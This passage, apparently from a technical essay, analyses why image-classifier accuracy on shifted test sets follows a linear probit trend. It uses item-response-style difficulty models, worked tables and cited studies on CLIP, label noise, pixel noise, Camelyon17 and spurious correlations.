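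Ordinary models may also guess. With a guessing floor c, accuracy becomes c + (1 − c)·Φ(z), where z is the probit the model would have without guessing. The number of classes fixes c, at about 0.1 for ten classes, so this correction needs no fitting. Without the floor, a model with 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 that loses as many probits as ResNet-110 would fall to 9.5 percent on CIFAR-10.1, which is below chance. With the floor, the predicted accuracy is 14.0 percent. On probit axes, a straight line through this prediction and ResNet-110 would have a slope of 0.90 instead of 1, so guessing can look like a wider spread of difficulty.

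Wrong labels in a test set limit the accuracy a model can reach. If a share w of the labels is wrong at random and no model reproduces the errors, every accuracy is multiplied by 1 − w. The table shows the probit gaps that would result from a uniform shift of 0.48.

| Accuracy on correctly labelled original images (%) | No wrong labels | 1% wrong on both test sets | 1% wrong on the original, 3% on the new |
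|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 93 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 99 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

If the two test sets have the same rate of label errors, the probit gap between them should shrink for the best models, because accuracy on both sets approaches the same ceiling. The CIFAR-10 results show no such shrinkage. With 1 percent of labels wrong on both sets, a model with a measured accuracy of 97 percent should lose about 0.39 probits, but the models at or above 95 percent lose 0.49 on average. This doesn't rule out label errors, because a somewhat higher error rate on the new test set would keep the gaps almost constant, as the last column shows. Label errors and a uniform shift can therefore together produce the same line as a slightly larger uniform shift alone.

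The two most accurate models that Miller and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 may show a limit to the linear trend. Both also learned from unlabelled images, and they lie below the line on CIFAR-10.2 but above it on CIFAR-10.1. The researchers could not tell whether the extra data or a bend in the trend at high accuracy was responsible. The difficulty model could explain the result if CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 have different accuracy ceilings, but testing this requires a count of the wrong labels.

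### Unequal discrimination

In item response theory, discrimination usually belongs to the question. Here it is the model that may have a steeper or flatter curve. Let model j classify an image correctly with probability Φ(a_j(s_j − τ)), where a_j is its steepness. Averaging over normally distributed difficulties gives

Φ⁻¹(A) = a_j(s_j − μ) / √(1 + a_j²σ²).

If the mean difficulty rises by Δμ, the model loses

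a_j·Δμ / √(1 + a_j²σ²)

probits. This loss now depends on the model, so the points scatter around the line. How much they scatter depends on the difficulty spread. When σ is 0, a model that is twice as steep loses twice as many probits. As σ grows, the loss tends to Δμ/σ for every model, whatever its steepness.

The next table gives the loss for three values of a, scaled so that a model with a = 1 loses 0.35 probits, as on ImageNetV2.

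| Steepness (a) | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

A wide spread hides differences in steepness because steepness matters only for images close to the model's skill, which are then few.

The 64 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet lose between 0.31 and 0.37 probits on ImageNetV2. If the difficulty spread is about 3, which fits how often models agree, a fourfold range of steepness would produce about that much scatter. The tight trend on ImageNetV2 is therefore poor evidence that models are equally steep, but it does rule out large differences in steepness combined with a small difficulty spread.

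Ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks, are a practical way to change steepness. If many equally skilled networks vote and their noise is independent, the majority is right on nearly every image whose difficulty is below their shared skill and wrong on nearly every image above it, so the curve approaches a step. With σ = 3, such an ensemble would lose 0.37 probits instead of 0.35, putting it less than 1 percentage point below the line.

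Real networks share some errors, so voting can't remove all the noise. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes images with features that suggest one particular wrong class, such as a sea background that suggests a ship, from images with misleading features that suggest several classes. Ensembling helps on the second kind. This fits the split between difficulty and noise, because a cue that misleads every network in the same way is part of the image's difficulty. The paper also scores each test image for confusion and finds that shifted test sets contain a smaller share of low-confusion images, which it identifies as a major source of the drop in accuracy.

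### More than one skill

Some models are much further from the line than unequal steepness would put them. To see what a second skill does, let a model have an ordinary skill s and another skill η (eta), and let b be the weight of the second skill in a test set. The chance of success is then Φ(s + bη − τ). Writing k for √(σ² + 1), the two probit accuracies are

z₁ = (s + b₁η − μ₁) / k₁

z₂ = (s + b₂η − μ₂) / k₂.

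Eliminating s as before leaves

z₂ = u·z₁ + v + (b₂ − b₁)·η / k₂.

The last term is the model's distance from the line. It is zero if both test sets give the second skill the same weight. If the weights differ but all models have the same η, the term is a constant, indistinguishable from added difficulty. A family of models with a different η should form a second line parallel to the first.

Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without further training (zero-shot) follow a second line, between the usual one and the diagonal. These models lose less accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 than models trained on CIFAR-10 do. To test them, the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, matched the ten classes by hand to ImageNet classes (which include more than 100 dog breeds), and predicted the CIFAR-10 class whose ImageNet match scored highest.

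Zero-shot models help split the usual drop in accuracy into two parts. They were not trained on CIFAR-10 images, so they should have no advantage on the original test set, and the accuracy they still lose suggests that the new images are inherently harder. The rest of the drop probably reflects the other models' familiarity with the original kind of image, which is η in the formula. All models trained on CIFAR-10 have about the same familiarity, so it looks like difficulty when only their accuracies are compared.

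Networks trained only on the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, lie above the usual line but closer to it than the zero-shot models do. Models pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-10 lie on the usual line.

The effect of pre-training depends on the dataset. Fine-tuned models stay on the line of models trained from scratch when tested on satellite images, but follow a different line on wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pre-training on ImageNet makes models more tolerant of changes in viewpoint, which helps with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite pictures taken from directly overhead. That would be a difference in b₂ − b₁.

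CLIP is the best-known exception on ImageNetV2, where it loses about half as many probits as ordinary models at the same accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether its training on captions was responsible. They took an image-only model that Google had pre-trained on JFT, an internal collection of 300 million images, and matched its classes to ImageNet's so that they could use it zero-shot. The model was about 5 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but just as far above the trend, so language training is not necessary for the effect.

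They also found that pre-trained models rose above the line during fine-tuning, peaked, and sank back to it by the end, although accuracy on both test sets kept rising. The peak was higher for larger models and for larger, more varied pre-training data. Models that started from random weights never rose significantly above the line. Pre-trained models may sink back because fine-tuning makes them forget their earlier training. In one test, a ResNet-18 fell from 69 to 39 percent on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning kept it at 63 percent, but it ended no further above the CIFAR-10.1 trend, which suggests that the sinking isn't simply due to losing the ability to classify ImageNet.

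A flatter curve might explain why CLIP leaves the line. With σ = 3, halving the loss on ImageNetV2 requires a steepness of about 0.19. This explanation can be tested, because a model with a curve that flat would often succeed on images that are much too hard for other models. At 75 percent accuracy, it should be right on about 35 percent of the images that no ordinary model classifies correctly, while an equally accurate model with the usual steepness should be right on fewer than 1 percent of them.

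Andreassen and colleagues measured this share and found that zero-shot CLIP correctly classified about 8 percent of the ImageNet images that all their ordinary models missed. The best model pre-trained on JFT, stopped at its peak, correctly classified 10 percent, or 237 images in 198 classes. Wrong labels lower these figures, but even if half of the images had wrong labels, the flat curve would still predict about 17 percent. The results therefore fit neither the usual curve nor a flatter one. They contradict a single difficulty scale, and adding a second skill makes them possible but does not explain why they occur.

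Mania and Sra suggested two reasons a model might leave the line. Its correct answers could fall on images that are much more common in the new test set, or its errors could be unlike those of earlier models. They guessed that CLIP left the line for the second reason. Andreassen and colleagues' findings support that guess: models off the line have higher dominance probabilities than models on it, while the two test distributions remain close in Mania and Sra's sense.

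A model can lie on the line without using the common difficulty scale. When Andreassen and colleagues retrained only CLIP's final layer on ImageNet, its advantage on ImageNetV2 almost vanished, but its dominance probabilities stayed higher than those of ordinary models. In the formula, such a model has an unusual η, but η has about equal weight on the two test sets.

These measurements date from 2021 and do not show where the strongest vision models of 2026 fall. A single test could distinguish the two trends. For a model with 90 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the usual trend predicts 82.4 percent on ImageNetV2, while CLIP's smaller drop in accuracy implies about 86.5 percent.

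### Shifts that change more than difficulty

On some test sets, even ordinary models scatter away from the line. The simplest case is a test set built from one model's errors. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and researchers fit its trend with two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. If images had exactly the same order of difficulty for every model, the difficulty model would explain a bend there, because every model weaker than ResNet-50 would score zero. With σ = 3, however, keeping only the original images that ResNet-50 misclassified would give a smooth trend with a slope of about 1.9 on probit axes. A sharp bend would therefore suggest that other models share more of ResNet-50's errors than a common difficulty scale accounts for.

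Random pixel noise is a more surprising exception. When Miller and colleagues added isotropic Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in every direction, to the CIFAR-10 test images, the probit line had an R² of only 0.44. When they gave noise of similar size the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Natural images vary a lot in broad patches of light and colour and much less in fine detail. Isotropic noise therefore obscures the fine detail first, while matched noise disturbs each pattern in proportion to how much that pattern varies in the images.

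A linear classifier shows why this matters. Suppose that images vary in two independent directions, with variances of 1 and 0.04. Classifier P uses only the first and classifier Q only the second, and both score 2 probits, or 97.7 percent. Isotropic noise with a variance of 0.12 multiplies each probit by the square root of the old variance over the new one:

P: 2·√(1/1.12) = 1.89, or 97.1 percent

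Q: 2·√(0.04/0.16) = 1.00, or 84.1 percent.

Matched noise with the same total variance would bring both classifiers to 96.4 percent accuracy. Equal accuracy on clean images does not predict which classifier will stay accurate under isotropic noise, so a single skill is not enough to describe them. Adding a second skill, such as low reliance on fine detail, allows models to scatter away from the line. The theory of Miller and colleagues explains this scatter for linear classifiers.

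Artificial changes do not always break the trend. Eight of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, including fog, frost and blur, give an R² of at least 0.94. Corruptions also tend to produce straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

Model accuracies scatter more widely on tissue slides, where the shift is natural. In Camelyon17-WILDS, models classify small patches of lymph-node slides by whether they contain a tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the shifted test set from another, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the original hospitals range from about 50 to 95 percent at the new one, a loss of 0 to 1.64 probits. The linear fit has an R² of 0.40.

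| Change to the experiment | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Average over ten training runs | 0.39 |
| Average, with training stopped early using a validation set from the original hospitals | 0.77 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet | 0.05 |
| Training with altered colours that imitate differences in staining | 0.77 |
| Altered colours, averaged over ten runs | 0.95 |

Part of the scatter may be sampling error, which the difficulty model allows. The new test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides. If all the patches on a slide succeeded or failed together, the set would be no more informative than ten images, and an accuracy of 75 percent would have a standard error of about 14 points. Miller and colleagues simulated this problem by filling test sets with altered copies of a few CIFAR-10 pictures. R² fell from 0.94 with many distinct pictures to 0.66 with few. Repeating a few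 pictures in the training set lowered R² much less.

The effect of training with altered colours suggests that tolerance to differences in staining acts as a second skill. When training gives every model a similar tolerance, one number again predicts most of the result. The evidence is incomplete because all the models trained this way are fairly accurate at the original hospitals, and less accurate ones might still scatter.

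The choice of original test set can also spoil a trend. An early version of the iWildCam wildlife dataset split photographs at random between training and testing. The cameras take pictures in bursts, so some test images were nearly identical to training images. Fine-tuned models all had similarly high accuracy on this test set, but their accuracy on new cameras varied widely, so the plotted points formed an almost vertical line. When the dataset's creators split the photographs by date instead, a clearer trend appeared. The difficulty model can explain the bunching, because near-copies are so easy that weaker and stronger models classify them about equally well.

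The training method can affect accuracy on the shifted test set even when original accuracy is equal. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 models using various optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. They compared adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, with simpler ones. Among models matched for original accuracy, those trained with the simpler optimisers did better on the shifted test set in 11 of 12 tasks. If a single skill determined accuracy on both test sets, the choice of optimiser should make no difference between models with equal original accuracy.

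### Shortcuts and curved trends

A spurious correlation gives models a shortcut. If most cats in the training pictures are indoors and most dogs outdoors, a model can use the background to tell them apart. It will then do well on the usual combinations and badly on indoor dogs. This breaks the single difficulty scale because relying on the background makes some images easier and others harder.

Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which a majority group made up about 90 percent of the training data and a minority group the rest. They plotted each model's accuracy on the minority group against its accuracy on the majority group, and the points fell close to a curve for every dataset. On probit axes, the points fell close to a straight line for the three datasets without a spurious correlation but still followed a curve for the three that had one.

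A controlled experiment supports the view that the shortcut causes the curve. Models had to sort pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars into things that fly and things that stay on land. The researchers varied how strongly being a vehicle or an animal correlated with the correct answer in the training data. They kept the total at 10,000 images, with 5,000 in each class, and always used 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. The trend curved more as the correlation grew stronger.

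Two skills can reproduce this. Let h be a model's reliance on the shortcut and, leaving out constants, write

z(majority) = s + h and z(minority) = s − h.

If h is the same for every model, the points lie on a line. They also do if h grows in fixed proportion to s, so a shortcut alone does not bend the trend. A curve appears when reliance grows quickly among weak models and then levels off or falls. Take three invented models:

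| Ordinary skill (s) | Reliance on shortcut (h) | Majority accuracy (%) | Minority accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 72.6 | 65.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 98.2 | 81.6 |

From the first model to the second, majority accuracy rises while minority accuracy falls. Liang and colleagues observed such stretches in their data. A falling trend contradicts the single-skill model more deeply than a curved one does, because assuming a different distribution of difficulty can straighten a rising curve, but a falling trend still falls under any transform that preserves the order of accuracies.

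The whole trend slopes downward on Colored MNIST, a version of MNIST in which a digit's colour is correlated with its label in training. Naganuma and colleagues note that this correlation reverses in the test set, so models that rely more on colour do better on held-out training data and worse on the test set. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong training labels, together with irrelevant features, can destroy the usual positive relation. The paper's earlier version (2024) gives a linear example in which more training data always improved original accuracy but, when labels were noisy, reduced accuracy on the shifted set. This effect comes from wrong labels in the training data, so it is unrelated to the ceiling that wrong test labels impose.

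Shortcuts also undermine a way of predicting accuracy without labels. When the trend is straight, the agreement between pairs of models often follows the same line as their accuracies, so researchers can estimate the line from unlabelled images. But models that take the same shortcut agree on the same wrong answers. Liang and colleagues found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when there was no spurious correlation, but gave estimates that were too high when there was one.

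A straight overall trend may hide such failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS 2025) searches shifted test sets for coherent groups of examples on which the positive trend breaks down, and finds them across widely used benchmarks. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at another.

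The size of such a group is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two models score 80 and 75 percent and the dominance probability is 5 percent. The better model alone is right on 10 percent of the images. On the other 90 percent, the weaker model leads by 83 to 78 percent. Even when models share a difficulty scale with ordinary noise, someone who picks the images after seeing the answers can therefore produce a reversal on most of a test set. The shared scale does not permit the same reversal among new models, so a test on models that played no part in the selection would give much stronger evidence.

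The straight trends may also depend on which benchmarks researchers build. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets show a positive trend because they leave out the changes in spurious correlation that would harm models. ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 fit this description, since their makers tried to match the original test sets. If the argument is right, a single difficulty scale does work on these benchmarks, but that is little evidence that it would work on test sets where a shortcut fails.

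### How many parameters are too many

Adding a second skill, η, lets the difficulty model fit any scatter. If each model has its own η, the fit is perfect but predicts nothing, because η just equals the model's distance from the trend line. Letting steepness differ between models also adds one number per model, but it is more restrictive. With σ = 3, a model of any steepness can lose at most 0.37 probits when the others lose 0.35.

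Counting shows when extra skills leave something to test. Take n models, an original test set and K shifted ones. With one skill, each shifted test set has a slope and an offset, and the remaining n − 2 accuracies on it are predictions. Suppose now that each model has q extra skills and each shifted test set has its own weights for them. Subtracting the free parameters from the number of accuracies, and allowing for the arbitrary zero points and units of the new skills, leaves

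(n − 2 − q)·(K − q)

independent predictions, as long as q is no larger than K. For 100 models, this gives:

| Extra skills (q) | 1 shifted test set | 2 shifted test sets | 5 shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 196 | 490 |
| 1 | 0 | 97 | 388 |
| 2 | – | 0 | 288 |

Fitting each extra skill takes roughly one shifted test set, so a second skill makes no testable predictions with ImageNetV2 alone but makes many with five test sets. For instance, it would predict that a model twice as far above the line as another on ObjectNet, in probits, is also twice as far above it on ImageNet-R. Existing results only partly constrain such a skill. Miller and colleagues found the two CLIP models above the line on all seven natural shifts of ImageNet they tested, as would happen if the advantage were a lasting property of the models. But Andreassen and colleagues found that one fully fine-tuned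 model had lost its advantage on ImageNetV2 and kept some of it on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, so the weight on the second skill must differ between test sets.

Fewer free parameters are needed if the training data determine η. Giving all zero-shot ImageNet models the same η adds one parameter for the whole family and predicts a line parallel to the usual one. Floors and ceilings need not be fitted, because the number of classes gives the floor and a careful relabelling of the test set would give the ceiling.

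Looking at individual images is a stricter test for a second skill, because such a skill should also predict which images a model gets right. Andreassen and colleagues inspected all 237 images that only their exceptional model classified correctly and saw no pattern in them.
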